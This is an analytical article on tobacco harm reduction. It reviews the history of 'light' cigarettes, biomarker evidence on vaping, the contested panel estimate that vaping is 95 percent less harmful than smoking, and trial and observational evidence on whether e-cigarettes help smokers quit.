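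Kessler barred the companies from using terms such as "light" and "mild". The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that they also had to publish corrective statements in newspapers, on television and on their websites. The companies appealed, and in May 2009 the appeals court unanimously upheld the main findings of fraud but sent four narrower issues back to the lower court.

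R.J. Reynolds (2010) told the Supreme Court that the labels accurately summarized the results of the standard machine test. This was largely true but beside the point, because the results were a very poor guide to what people inhaled. The companies had also argued that the FTC had in effect approved the labels. The appeals court disagreed and noted that the case rested on whole marketing campaigns as well as the wording of the labels.

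By then an EU directive already required member states to ban, by September 30, 2003, terms suggesting that one tobacco product was less harmful than another, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2002). Two tobacco companies challenged the directive at the European Court of Justice and lost, the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported. In the United States, manufacturers had to stop producing cigarettes labeled "light", "low" or "mild" from June 22, 2010, unless the FDA specifically allowed it. According to the FDA's *Light, Low, Mild or Similar Descriptors*, the reasons were that smokers of light cigarettes do not have a lower risk of disease, and that switching to them does not help people quit and may make them less keen to try.

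After the bans, companies used the word "smooth", or packs in white, silver or gold, to give the same impression, according to *Tobacco package health warnings about product manipulations*. More recently, the machine test has been disputed in the Netherlands, where critics call ventilated cigarettes "sjoemelsigaretten", or fraudulent cigarettes. A Rotterdam court affirmed that the international version of the test underestimates what smokers take in, as *Protecting public health and the environment* recounts.

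### Whether vaping repeats the failure

This history is a good reason to distrust company claims, laboratory readings and even the endorsement of health authorities, but it does not show that e-cigarettes fail in the same way. Low-tar cigarettes failed because smokers could not restore their usual nicotine intake without also taking in more tar. If vaping had the same flaw, people who got as much nicotine from it as smokers get from cigarettes would also take in similar amounts of the other toxicants. Researchers can check this by testing vapers' urine or blood, without relying on a machine to imitate puffing.

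*Comparison of biomarkers of exposure among US adult smokers* (Holt, Shiffman and colleagues, 2023) made almost exactly this comparison. The 151 people who only vaped had about as much nicotine in their bodies as the 1,341 who only smoked, but significantly lower levels of 16 of the 18 other substances measured. For nine substances, their levels did not differ significantly from those of nonusers. The researchers worked for the vape company Juul Labs and a consultancy, Pinney Associates, which is a reason for caution. However, their data came from a large national survey. Using an earlier round of that survey, Goniewicz and colleagues, who included scientists from three US health agencies, had similarly found that vapers had higher levels of toxicants than people who had never used tobacco but lower levels than smokers.

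Trials that assign people to different products are less open to the objection that vapers and smokers are different kinds of people. In *Biomarkers of Tobacco Exposure Decrease After Smokers Switch to an E-Cigarette*, Round, Chen and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned smokers to Vuse e-cigarettes or nicotine gum for five days in a controlled setting, and 153 people completed the study. Markers of toxicants other than nicotine fell by between 30 and more than 85 percent, with similar drops in both groups. Since gum produces no smoke, this is close to the largest drop anyone could expect in five days. The lead researcher worked for a company affiliated with Reynolds, which sells Vuse, and five supervised days without cigarettes are not much like ordinary life.

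*Reduced Nicotine Cigarettes and E-Cigarettes in High-Risk Populations* reports three longer trials in which some participants got cigarettes with very little nicotine and others got these plus e-cigarettes in flavors they preferred. After 16 weeks, the group given e-cigarettes had less carbon monoxide in their breath and less NNAL, a marker of the tobacco carcinogen NNK, in their urine. The groups did not differ in cotinine, so adding e-cigarettes lowered exposure to smoke without lowering nicotine intake, the opposite of what happened with light cigarettes.

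Comparisons with people who use no tobacco or nicotine are less clear. Goniewicz and colleagues found about five times as much NNAL in vapers as in people who had never used tobacco. *Inflammatory and Carcinogenic Biomarker Signatures in E-Cigarette Users*, a meta-analysis, put the ratio at nearly 32, though it also cites an earlier study that found 3.7. The highest figure deserves some suspicion because it is so far from the other two. Past smoking may explain part of vapers' higher levels, since 93 percent of the vapers in the Goniewicz study had smoked and some markers stay in the body for a long time.

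Evidence from teenagers is useful because they have had less time to smoke. Hammond and colleagues found that teenagers who only vaped had about the same exposure as nonusers to acrolein and acrylonitrile, two toxic chemicals in smoke, but more exposure to toluene, a solvent. They had less exposure to NNK than smokers did. The vaping group had only 73 teenagers instead of the planned 180, so the study could easily have missed modest differences between them and nonusers.

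These studies make a repeat of the low-tar story very unlikely for smokers who switch completely, but they do not show that vaping is safe. Researchers mostly chose which chemicals to test based on their importance in cigarette smoke, so the tests could miss effects specific to e-cigarettes, such as those of inhaling a flavoring for 30 years. Monograph 13 accepted that future nicotine devices might reduce disease, but put the burden of proof on whoever made the claim and asked for evidence of both a lower dose and a real biological effect. The evidence on dose is now good, but direct evidence on long-term disease will take much longer.

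### Industry interests and the treaty

The precautionary camp also has an argument about who should take part in making policy. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption* (August 2025) set it out before that November's treaty meeting in Geneva. Several governments had asked the meeting to discuss the industry's use of "harm reduction" to sell new products, and the organizers combined their requests into one agenda item.

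The secretariat pointed out that the treaty's members had never specifically considered how to carry out their duty under Article 5.2(b) to reduce nicotine addiction, and that their reporting form had no question about it. It also cited Article 5.3 and the principle of an irreconcilable conflict with the industry. It argued that the industry and its allies were using unproven health claims to market new products and avoid regulation, so governments needed to keep those claims from undermining their efforts to reduce addiction. It proposed no new rule, only that members might share their experience and offer further guidance.

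The secretariat also quoted the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health, who had accused companies of "co-opting the harm reduction narrative" and presenting themselves as the solution to problems they had largely created. Earlier decisions by the treaty's members had asked governments to protect policy from all commercial interests in e-cigarettes, which would include independent vape firms as well as cigarette companies.

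The argument is strong as a rule about lobbying but weaker as a guide to whether e-cigarettes help smokers, because a company can have a bad motive and still be right. The secretariat did not discuss Article 1(d), which makes harm reduction part of tobacco control, or explain how to tell an industry ally from someone who independently reached a similar conclusion. TobaccoTactics draws a somewhat clearer line. It would apply Article 5.3 to vape makers that belong to the tobacco industry and to outside organizations that lobby for it.

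Many supporters of vaping belong to neither group. John Britton, a British epidemiologist who signed a 2014 letter urging WHO to support harm reduction, said, "I'm no apologist for or friend of the tobacco industry", Medical Xpress reported. He thought cigarette companies would inevitably try to exploit a new source of nicotine, and saw this as a risk to manage. ASH, which has campaigned against those companies since the 1970s, worried that warnings about vaping were discouraging smokers from switching. Some supporters do have ties to the industry. Gerry Stimson, one of the letter's organizers, was open about his relations with it, and the Swedish psychologist Karl Fagerström had accepted its money.

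Simon Capewell, a public health professor at Liverpool, feared that companies were using e-cigarettes as a "trojan horse" to get into health ministries. Companies could do that even if most defenders of e-cigarettes were independent. Health officials who recommended low-tar cigarettes in the 1960s also thought they were helping smokers, but they had no good measurements of what smokers were absorbing.

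## How much less harmful than smoking: the 95 percent estimate

The common estimate that vaping does about 5 percent of the harm of smoking comes mainly from a two-day workshop in London in July 2013. The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which the psychopharmacologist David Nutt had founded in 2010, brought together 12 specialists from several countries to compare the harms of nicotine products. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) reported that cigarettes scored almost 100 for harm and e-cigarettes 4.

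### How the panel scored nicotine products

The panel used multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a method for comparing options on several measures that have no common unit. For instance, lung disease, lost income and littered cigarette butts are all harms, but nobody can add them up directly.

The panel first chose 12 products, from cigarettes to nicotine patches, and 14 kinds of harm. It took the harms from earlier studies of other drugs, but dropped two kinds of mental impairment because there was little evidence that nicotine products cause them. Seven of the harms, such as death, illness and dependence, affect users, and the other seven, such as injury, crime and economic cost, affect other people.

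The panel then scored every product on every harm. The worst product for a given harm got 100, and zero meant no harm. A product half as bad as the worst one got 50.

The panel then weighted each harm by how large the gap was between the most and least harmful products and how much that gap mattered. It gave the top weight among harms to users to illness caused directly by the product, and the top weight among harms to others to economic cost. It judged that the gap in economic cost mattered 70 percent as much as the gap in illness, and reduced the weights for harms to others accordingly. A computer program rescaled all the weights to add up to 100, which left 67 for harms to users and 33 for harms to others.

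If *w* is the weight of each harm and *s* is a product's score on it, then:

Total harm = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₄s₁₄) / 100

For example, a harm with a weight of 20 would add 20 points to a product's total if the product scored 100 on that harm, but only 1 point if it scored 5.

| Product | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 99.6 |
| Small cigars | 67 |
| Pipes | 22 |
| Water pipes | 14 |
| Snus | 5 |
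| E-cigarettes | 4 |
| Nicotine replacement therapy | about 2 |

The panel thought e-cigarettes were more likely than cigarettes to cause a fatal overdose. Nutt, Phillips and colleagues later explained in *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (2016) that this was because someone could get at the nicotine liquid inside.

These totals are weighted judgments, not measured death rates. Nobody had followed vapers long enough to count deaths from diseases that develop slowly. The panel acknowledged that it had little hard evidence on most of the harms for most of the products, and that research on the hazards of e-cigarettes was at a very early stage.

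The totals also mix how dangerous a product is with how many people use it. Small cigars scored 100, the same as cigarettes, on three of the most important harms to users. Their total was much lower mainly because fewer people smoke them, so they do less harm to others and cost countries less. Yet people smoke small cigars much as they smoke cigarettes, and most countries would classify them as cigarettes, so a smoker who switched to them because of these totals would be making a mistake.

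For a smoker thinking of switching, the relevant comparison is harm to users alone. The panel gave e-cigarettes 4 points, nearly all for harm to users, and gave cigarettes about 67 points for harm to users. E-cigarettes therefore scored about 6 percent as high as cigarettes, which is not meaningfully different from 5 percent given how rough the scores are.

### How the estimate became official advice

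On August 19, 2015, Public Health England, then the national public health agency, publicized the estimate in *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*. Ann McNeill of King's College London and Peter Hajek of Queen Mary University of London had led the review. They wrote that the existing figure still seemed reasonable and did not calculate a new one, citing the Nutt paper and a briefing for a parliamentary group on pharmacy.

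Public Health England later strengthened its wording from "around" to "at least", describing vaping as "at least 95% less harmful" in *PHE Health Harms campaign encourages smokers to quit*. "Around" allows for error in both directions, but "at least" turns a panel's best guess into a minimum, which the panel's work cannot support. The Royal College of Physicians and the National Health Service also adopted the figure, according to *E-cigarettes*, a critical 2018 review of the research.

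### Objections to the panel

On August 28, 2015, the Lancet attacked Public Health England in an editorial titled *E-cigarettes*. It called the panel study an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" for the agency's main message, and complained that neither the agency nor its reviewers had passed on the panel's caveats. It also objected to how the panel was chosen and who paid for it. In the BMJ the following month, the public health researchers Martin McKee and Simon Capewell argued that both the benefits and the harms of e-cigarettes were uncertain.

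Nutt and colleagues replied that there was abundant evidence on cigarettes, and that the scarcity of serious harm from e-cigarettes was also evidence, because people had bought millions of them since 2006. That scarcity is good evidence against a common harm that appears quickly, but it provides very little evidence about lung cancer, which takes decades to develop.

The Lancet unfairly described the panelists as having "no prespecified expertise in tobacco control". They had published more than 300 papers relevant to nicotine and tobacco harm, and one was the policy director of the campaign group ASH. But the organizers had used no formal criteria to choose them, so an equally qualified panel might have given different answers. Nutt and colleagues said they had tried other scores and weights and found the results very robust, but this test still started from the judgments of the same 12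 people. E-cigarettes scored low on all the harms that counted most, so almost any sensible set of weights would give them a low total. The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether the scores were right, and the panel had little data to base them on.

A company called Euroswiss Health funded the panel's work, with support from LIAF, an Italian anti-smoking league. One panelist, Riccardo Polosa, was LIAF's chief scientific adviser and had consulted for an e-cigarette distributor. The journal's editors disclosed that another panelist, Karl Fagerström, had connections with a company associated with British American Tobacco, but decided that this should not prevent publication.

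Nutt and colleagues said that Euroswiss Health had told them it took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies, and that neither sponsor had influenced the process. According to the 2018 review, the company's chief executive had reportedly taken money from British American Tobacco to write a book about nicotine and harm reduction. Both statements could be true. The reported payment doesn't show that the scores were biased, but such ties matter more for a panel's judgments than for a laboratory measurement, which other researchers can repeat. A second panel with different members and funders could check the scores.

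Public Health England told The Grocer, a trade magazine, that it had commissioned and paid for its review, and that independent academics had written it. This was a fair defense of the review but did not address the funding of the panel study behind the 95 percent estimate. Martin McKee and Simon Capewell had written that health officials needed advice "free from any suspicion of influence by vested interests". In *Ann McNeill and colleagues reply to Martin McKee and Simon Capewell*, McNeill, Brose and colleagues (2015) called this offensive, said they had never taken tobacco or e-cigarette industry money, and added that their two critics were not experts in the field.

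Public Health England and 11 other organizations, including ASH and Cancer Research UK, also replied to the BMJ article. They agreed in the Royal College of Physicians' *Joint statement from public health bodies* that e-cigarettes were "significantly less harmful than smoking" but gave no percentage. Some supporters of harm reduction would have preferred that Public Health England had never given one. One supporter wrote in the R Street Institute's *British government backs e-cigarettes for smokers* that experts agreed vaping was vastly safer but that no hard data supported any particular number.

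### Newer devices

Even if the estimate was right in 2013, it may not apply to later products. Thomas Eissenberg of Virginia Commonwealth University and five other researchers argued this in a 2020 editorial, summarized in VCU News' *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are ‘95% safer’ is not valid*. They wrote that many newer devices were 10 to 20 times as powerful as most of those sold in 2013, with some reaching 200 watts or more. More power produces more aerosol, which exposes users to more nicotine and other toxicants.

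The liquids had changed too. Makers were selling thousands of flavors, many containing chemicals that are safe to eat but have unknown effects on the lungs. Some nicotine salt liquids contained more than 60 milligrams of nicotine per milliliter. England has limited the concentration to 20 milligrams since May 2017, so a single percentage may not apply to both the English and American markets.

Eissenberg and colleagues were right that no fixed number can cover products that change this much, but not every change makes vaping more dangerous. With a stronger liquid, someone can get the same amount of nicotine from less aerosol, and may therefore inhale less of everything else in it.

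Eissenberg also said nobody knew whether vaping was less, equally or more lethal than smoking. That is true in that no study has counted deaths over a lifetime of vaping, but it understates what researchers know. Chemical evidence and tests of vapers' urine and blood make it very unlikely that vaping is as lethal as smoking. *No, vapes aren't 95% less harmful than cigarettes*, a 2023 article in The Conversation, goes further and calls the estimate wrong. Weak evidence for the estimate is a reason not to rely on it, but does not show that vaping is more harmful than the estimate implies.

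### Evidence that does not rest on the panel

In a September 2015 blog post, *E-cigarettes*, Public Health England defended its position by saying that most of the harmful chemicals in smoke are absent from e-cigarette aerosol, and that those that remain are mostly at less than 5 percent of their level in smoke, often a hundredth or a thousandth of it. This makes a large reduction in harm plausible. But the total harm depends on which chemicals remain, how toxic they are and how much aerosol people inhale, so the percentages for individual chemicals are not enough to calculate the overall reduction in harm.

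Researchers can compare cancer risks by combining the amount of each carcinogen with an estimate of its potency. Public Health England's *Evidence review of e-cigarettes and heated tobacco products 2018* reports one such calculation, which put the cancer potency of e-cigarettes mostly below 0.5 percent of that of smoking. The result covers only carcinogens that researchers have measured and whose potency they can estimate. The reviewers thought the risks of heart and lung disease were also likely to be substantially lower than those of smoking, but said nobody had quantified them.

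Biomarkers, the traces of chemicals in people's urine or blood, provide further support. In two studies, vapers' levels of acrolein, a strong airway irritant, were consistent with those of nonsmokers. The US National Academies concluded in 2018 that switching completely from cigarettes to e-cigarettes reduces exposure to many of the toxicants and carcinogens in smoke, a finding that economists cite in VoxEU's *Research claims link between e-cigarettes and respiratory disease*. These results fit the studies of smokers who switched, and they do not depend on opinions about how to weigh one harm against another.

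Turning biomarkers into a single estimate of harm is much harder. One attempt suggested that vaping could be up to a third as harmful as smoking. That is probably an upper limit, because smokers also take in many toxicants that the tests do not measure. The risk of heart disease is especially hard to estimate because even light smoking raises it considerably. Cutting exposure by 95 percent may therefore cut the risk of a heart attack by much less.

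*A Comparative Health Risk Assessment of Electronic Cigarettes and Conventional Cigarettes* (2017) used a different method from the panel's and supported Public Health England's claim. That support is weaker than it seems, because the researchers warned that they had limited data on the long-term effects of vaping and that their scores for e-cigarettes were probably biased toward low risk.

The FDA has assumed a higher risk than the 95 percent estimate implies. When it analyzed a proposed ban on menthol cigarettes, it assumed that e-cigarettes were 15 percent as toxic as cigarettes, and that people who both smoked and vaped had about the same risk as people who only smoked. UCSF's *Actual human disease data contradicts low assumed e-cigarette risk FDA uses* objected that the agency cited no specific evidence for either assumption, and argued that studies of disease in vapers pointed to a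 higher risk.

### Former smokers and people who never smoked

Because most adult vapers have smoked, a study can make vaping look harmful even if it isn't. Suppose that 10 percent of people who have ever smoked develop a lung disease, compared with 2 percent of people who never smoked, and that vaping has no effect. If 93 percent of vapers have smoked, about 9.4 percent of vapers will get the disease. If only 30 percent of people who don't vape have smoked, 4.4 percent of them will get it. Vapers would then have more than twice the rate of disease, entirely because more of them have smoked.

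Researchers can adjust for smoking history, but the category "former smoker" includes people who smoked for two years and people who smoked for forty. Illness can also lead people to vape, because smokers who start to cough or wheeze have a reason to switch. A survey that measures vaping and disease at the same time cannot show which came first. The economists writing for VoxEU questioned the reported link with respiratory disease.

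Public Health England reported in 2018 that small studies had found improved breathing in some smokers who switched to vaping, while other studies had found respiratory symptoms in teenagers who experimented with e-cigarettes. Both findings can be true because the smokers were giving up something more harmful, while many of the teenagers may not have been smokers. Eissenberg and colleagues also cited short-term effects on heart rate and blood pressure, but these effects do not show how large any long-term risk to the heart is or how it compares with the risk from smoking.

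Even 5 percent of the harm of smoking would be substantial for someone who has never smoked, as Public Health England itself noted in its 2015 blog post. If smoking kills half of lifelong smokers and the 5 percent applied directly to deaths, vaping would kill about one in 40 lifelong vapers.

A 2023 systematic review found conclusive evidence that e-cigarettes can cause poisoning, immediate toxic effects from inhaling and addiction in nonsmokers, according to *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation*. England's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities concluded that vaping carries some risk and that its long-term effects are unknown, which was still the case in 2025, according to Hammond and colleagues.

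### What could replace the estimate

Separate estimates for cancer, heart disease and lung disease would be better than a single 95 percent figure. They would give different ranges for smokers who switch completely, people who both smoke and vape, and people who never smoked, and would distinguish between types of device.

Vapers who have never smoked would be the most informative people to follow, since past smoking cannot explain their illnesses. But few older adults fit that description, and young people rarely get the diseases in question. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who never smoked develops a certain disease over ten years, and that vaping raises the risk by half. Among 10,000 such vapers, there would be about 15 cases instead of 10. Even if vaping had no effect, 15 or more cases would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. Researchers would need to follow many more people,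 or follow them for many more years, to be confident that vaping was responsible.

Former smokers are easier to find, and comparing those who vape with similar people who quit without vaping could show whether vaping adds to the risk left by smoking. Researchers would need to record how long and how heavily people smoked, and keep checking whether they had started again. They would also need to record which devices people used and measure what they absorbed. Otherwise, nobody would know how far the results of a 30-year study applied to the devices on sale when it ended.

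## Whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit

Smokers gain from a less harmful product only if they give up cigarettes for it. People who argue about whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the devices work when researchers provide them in a trial, and others ask whether they work when people buy them in a shop. They also disagree about whether someone who stops smoking but keeps vaping has succeeded.

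### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, regularly updates its review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking. The latest version, from August 26, 2026, covers 80 randomized trials with 29,861 participants, according to Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods*. Because the trials assign treatments at random, the groups should, on average, be equally keen to quit.

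Each of the main comparisons uses only some of these trials. The figures below, mostly from Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, count people who stopped smoking for at least six months.

| Nicotine e-cigarettes compared with | Trials | Participants | Extra quitters per 100 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 11 | 4,114 | about 4 | high |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 7 | 1,918 | about 2 | moderate |
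| Counseling alone or no support | 11 | 7,214 | about 3 to 5 | lower |

*Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), the previous version of the review, defines "high certainty" as being very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "moderate certainty" as believing that it is probably close but could be substantially different. The rating does not mean that the effect is large. Roughly 90 of every 100 people who try to quit with an e-cigarette are still smoking or have relapsed six months later.

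In the trials, people were 61 percent more likely to quit with e-cigarettes than with nicotine replacement therapy (NRT). The reviewers assume that about 6 in 100 people quit with NRT, so about 10 in 100 would quit with e-cigarettes, or four more. Clearing the Air's *Vapes make smokers 61 per cent more likely to quit than patches* (2026) reported a plausible range of one to seven more for this estimate. In a clinic where 10 in 100 people quit with NRT, the same ratio would give six more with e-cigarettes.

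The comparison with counseling or no support is less certain because participants knew what they were getting, and those given e-cigarettes got more help. Lindson and colleagues think the other two comparisons make this benefit more believable. More smokers quit with nicotine e-cigarettes than with nicotine-free ones, which suggests that the nicotine helps. More also quit with nicotine e-cigarettes than with NRT, which suggests that the hand-to-mouth habit and the feel of inhaling help too. The second inference is weaker because some e-cigarettes also deliver nicotine faster than patches or gum.

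The 2025 version included trials that six of its authors had worked on, though they did not assess their own trials. Leaving out trials funded by the tobacco or vaping industry did not change the conclusions, and slightly raised the estimated benefit of e-cigarettes over nicotine replacement therapy.

Other reviewers have found similar effects but have not always been as confident. Li and colleagues reviewed five trials in *Electronic cigarettes versus nicotine-replacement therapy for smoking cessation*. They pooled two of them and found that e-cigarettes raised the chance of quitting for at least six months by 67 percent compared with NRT, but they rated the evidence as low certainty. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) compared eight reviews and found that all the estimates favored e-cigarettes over NRT, by between 17 and 67 percent, though several were also compatible with no difference. Angela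 Difeng Wu, the lead author, called the evidence "clear and consistent", SciTechDaily reported. The estimates do all point in the same direction, but the eight reviews draw on many of the same trials, so they don't independently confirm the result. In addition, 11 of the 14 people who wrote the overview also wrote the Cochrane review.

### What individual trials found

One of the most influential trials took place in English stop-smoking services between 2015 and 2018. Peter Hajek, who had co-led Public Health England's 2015 review, ran it with a large team. *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek, Phillips-Waller, Przulj and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 886 smokers to one of two treatments. One group chose its own nicotine-replacement products, typically a patch plus something faster-acting, and got them for up to three months. The other got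 a refillable e-cigarette and one bottle of liquid, and then had to buy its own supplies. Both groups had weekly counseling for at least four weeks.

Participants counted as having quit if they smoked no more than five cigarettes in total from two weeks after their quit date until the end of the year, and then passed a breath test for carbon monoxide. The researchers counted dropouts as smokers. After a year, 79 of 438 people in the e-cigarette group had quit (18.0 percent), compared with 44 of 446 in the nicotine replacement therapy (NRT) group (9.9 percent). One extra person quit for about every 12 who got an e-cigarette instead of NRT.

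Participants knew which product they had, and those who thought NRT was second best may have tried less hard. Queen Mary University of London, where Hajek works, acknowledged this, but said the team had recruited only people with no strong preference and that the NRT group did at least as well as patients in routine practice. An editorial published with the trial added that counselors also knew who was using what and may have influenced expectations, according to HCPLive's *For quitting, e-cigarettes outperform nicotine replacement options*. The trial may also have been a harder test of NRT, because about 75 percent of participants had already used it and were still smoking, while only about 42 percent had tried e-cigarettes. These problems could have inflated the difference, but they would have to be large to explain all of it.

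In 2024, Reto Auer and colleagues published a Swiss trial with similar results. They gave one group free e-cigarettes and liquids as well as counseling. The other group got counseling and a voucher to spend on anything, including NRT. After six months, more people in the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, but fewer had stopped using nicotine altogether.

Quit rates depend heavily on how quitting is defined. *Cessation of Smoking Trial in the Emergency Department (COSTED)* tested e-cigarettes on smokers in emergency departments, most of whom had presumably not come for help with smoking. After six months, 7.2 percent of the e-cigarette group had not smoked since the start and had passed a biochemical test, compared with 4.1 percent of the control group. By self-report alone, 23.3 percent of the e-cigarette group and 12.9 percent of the control group had not smoked in the past week.

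The results depended even more on the definition of quitting in *The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year*. After a year, 23.6 percent of people who had been offered nicotine e-cigarettes and counseling had not smoked in the past week, compared with 9.9 percent of those offered counseling alone. Under 4 percent of any group had stayed off cigarettes for the whole year. E-cigarettes without nicotine did nearly as well on the past-week measure, at 19.7 percent, so the habit of vaping, or simply getting a device, may account for much of the benefit.

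### Quitters who still vape

In the English trial, 63 of the 79 quitters in the e-cigarette group were still vaping after a year, while only 4 of the 44 quitters in the NRT group were still using NRT. A summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians described those still vaping as "still hooked on nicotine, just not tobacco."

The result reverses if success means stopping both cigarettes and the assigned product. Sixteen people in the e-cigarette group (3.7 percent) did so, compared with 40 in the NRT group (9.0 percent). Nine of the NRT quitters were vaping instead, but the NRT group would still have had more successes without them. The groups differed somewhat less in nicotine use, because some quitters who still vaped had switched to nicotine-free liquid.

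Which standard to use depends on how harmful vaping is and how much addiction matters. For every 100 people, the e-cigarette group had about eight more who had quit smoking than the NRT group, and about 12 more who had quit smoking but still vaped. If people who both smoked and vaped were no worse off than other smokers, vaping would have to be about two-thirds as harmful as smoking to cancel the e-cigarette group's advantage. If vaping does 5 percent of the harm of smoking, addiction would have to be roughly twice as bad as all the other harm of smoking combined before the NRT group had the better result. Someone who cares mainly about disease should clearly prefer the e-cigarette group's result, but someone who wants to end nicotine use should not.

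Some supporters of e-cigarettes don't regard long-term vaping as harmless. The trial's researchers said it could be "seen as problematic" because the health risks are unknown, MDedge reported. CEBM's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025) reported that 54 percent of people who used e-cigarettes to quit were still vaping six months after starting. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the Cochrane review's senior author, regards vaping as a step toward giving up nicotine and is working on a review of ways to help people quit vaping.

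Continued vaping might also stop people from going back to cigarettes. *Continuing use of e‐cigarettes after stopping smoking and relapse* (Hajek, Przulj and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the English trial. Among people who had stopped smoking at six months, 37.6 percent of the e-cigarette group were smoking again at one year, compared with 52.2 percent of the NRT group. An earlier pooled analysis of observational studies found more relapse among vapers. Hajek and colleagues suggest that the nonvapers in those studies had often quit longer ago, which makes relapse less likely, or had been less dependent on cigarettes.

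They argue that their result suggests cause and effect because chance assigned the groups. Chance did assign everyone who entered the trial, but this analysis includes only those who had managed to quit, and the two treatments may have worked for different kinds of people. The relapse data also came from participants' own reports, without a biochemical check.

Dual use was also common. Of those in the e-cigarette group who were vaping at one year and reported the strength of their liquid, about 70 percent did not meet the trial's definition of quitting. In *Patterns of e-Cigarette Use and Smoking Cessation Outcomes*, Pesola, Myers Smith and colleagues (2025) found that 23.9 percent of those who were both smoking and vaping one week after their quit date had stopped smoking by week four, compared with 5.0 percent of those who were only smoking.

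Of the 161 people who were both smoking and vaping at week four, 5 counted as quitters at one year, as did 1 of the 239 who were only smoking. The numbers were low largely because the definition of quitting allowed only five cigarettes in total after week two, and anyone still smoking at week four had probably used them up. Among people smoking at six months, 24.6 percent of those who also vaped had reduced their smoke intake by at least half at one year, compared with 5.2 percent of those who only smoked.

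Pesola and colleagues advise clinicians to reassure smokers who worry about dual use. The data support telling people to keep trying after a bad first week, but they don't show that vaping caused the later success. People who kept using their e-cigarettes may have been trying harder than those who had gone back to cigarettes alone. All the participants were trying to quit at the start, unlike many dual users in the general population, whose exposure to toxicants is about the same as other smokers'.

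### Why observational studies disagree

Outside trials, smokers who vape often seem only as likely to quit as other smokers, or less likely. In 2016 Sara Kalkhoran and Stanton Glantz pooled 20 studies, nearly all observational, and found that the odds of quitting were 28 percent lower among people who used e-cigarettes. Glantz and two other researchers pooled more studies in 2021 and found no clear association overall. Daily vapers were more likely to quit than nonvapers, and occasional vapers were less likely.

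*Role of e-cigarettes and pharmacotherapy during attempts to quit cigarette smoking* followed 2,443 American daily smokers who had tried to quit around 2013 or 2014. About 10 percent of those who used e-cigarettes had been off cigarettes for at least a year when the study ended, about the same as among those who used medication or nicotine replacement therapy and those who used nothing. The researchers matched people with similar characteristics to make the comparison fairer.

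This is weaker evidence against e-cigarettes than it looks. Compared with people who used no product, e-cigarette users could plausibly have had anything from 4 fewer quitters per 100 to 6 more, a range that includes the benefit Cochrane found. NRT and other medication did no better than nothing either, although trials have shown that NRT works. Either these aids help much less outside trials, or matching failed to remove the differences between people who use an aid and people who don't.

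The second explanation is quite plausible, because smokers who find it hard to quit are more likely to look for help, so the people using an aid may have had worse chances from the start. Researchers call this confounding. They can adjust for characteristics they measured, such as cigarettes per day, but not for everything that makes quitting hard. Confounding can also make e-cigarettes look more effective than they are, if people who buy them are more determined to quit.

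Many studies also enroll only current smokers and then compare those who vape with those who don't. This leaves out everyone who has already quit by vaping. Suppose 100 smokers take up vaping, and 15 quit smoking before the study starts. If 5 of the remaining 85 quit during the study, their quit rate is 5.9 percent. Among 100 similar smokers who don't vape, suppose 5 quit before the study and 8 of the remaining 95 quit during it, a rate of 8.4 percent. The study would show a lower quit rate among vapers, although 20 of them quit in all, compared with 13 of the others.

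How often people vape is also linked to quitting, but Pesola and colleagues point out that daily vaping could either help people quit or just be a sign that vaping already suits them. Findings about flavors have the same problem. In the English trial, 20.2 percent of people still using tobacco flavor at one year had quit smoking, compared with 36.9 percent of those using other flavors. But in an industry-funded trial cited by Lindson and colleagues, people randomly assigned a choice of flavors did no better than those limited to tobacco flavor, though the estimate was imprecise.

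Older studies are also a poor guide to newer devices, which generally deliver more nicotine. In an early trial, a low-nicotine device helped about as few smokers quit as patches did.

The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Glantz and his coauthors accepted in 2021 that free e-cigarettes help smokers quit when researchers provide them as a treatment, but they objected to using this as evidence about products people buy themselves. Hajek and colleagues said that their results might not apply to less dependent smokers or to people who vape for reasons other than quitting.

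### E-cigarettes as consumer products

Most people who vape have not enrolled in a trial. They choose their own device, often get no counseling, and may not be trying to quit. Even if e-cigarettes work well as a treatment in trials, they could help these people much less. They could also help more, if they lead smokers who would never visit a clinic to give up cigarettes.

The English trial was closer to ordinary use than some other trials, because participants had to buy their own liquid and could change devices. At one year, only 37 percent of those still vaping were using the original model. But all the participants had asked for help with quitting, and they had weekly counseling.

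A few studies have given smokers even less support. Lindson and colleagues pooled two trials, with 2,652 participants, that gave smokers advice about quitting with e-cigarettes but no device. The advice made no clear difference, but everyone in one of the trials was already vaping when it began, so the advice could hardly have prompted them to start. In another study, researchers gave free e-cigarettes to 871 people in a deprived area, and 5 percent were off cigarettes after a year. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have quit anyway.

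In 2023, Matthew Carpenter and colleagues came closer to a real test of unguided use. They gave American smokers free e-cigarettes with little instruction, whether or not they wanted to quit, and more of them stopped smoking than in a group that got none. This is encouraging, but people who get a free device may not behave like people who pay for one.

National quit rates are also broadly consistent with a benefit. In 2017 Shu-Hong Zhu and colleagues reported that American smokers were quitting at a higher rate than before e-cigarettes became popular. Emma Beard and colleagues found that attempts to quit in England succeeded more often as more smokers used e-cigarettes. Taxes, campaigns and attitudes to smoking were changing at the same time, so these trends cannot show how much of the improvement came from vaping.

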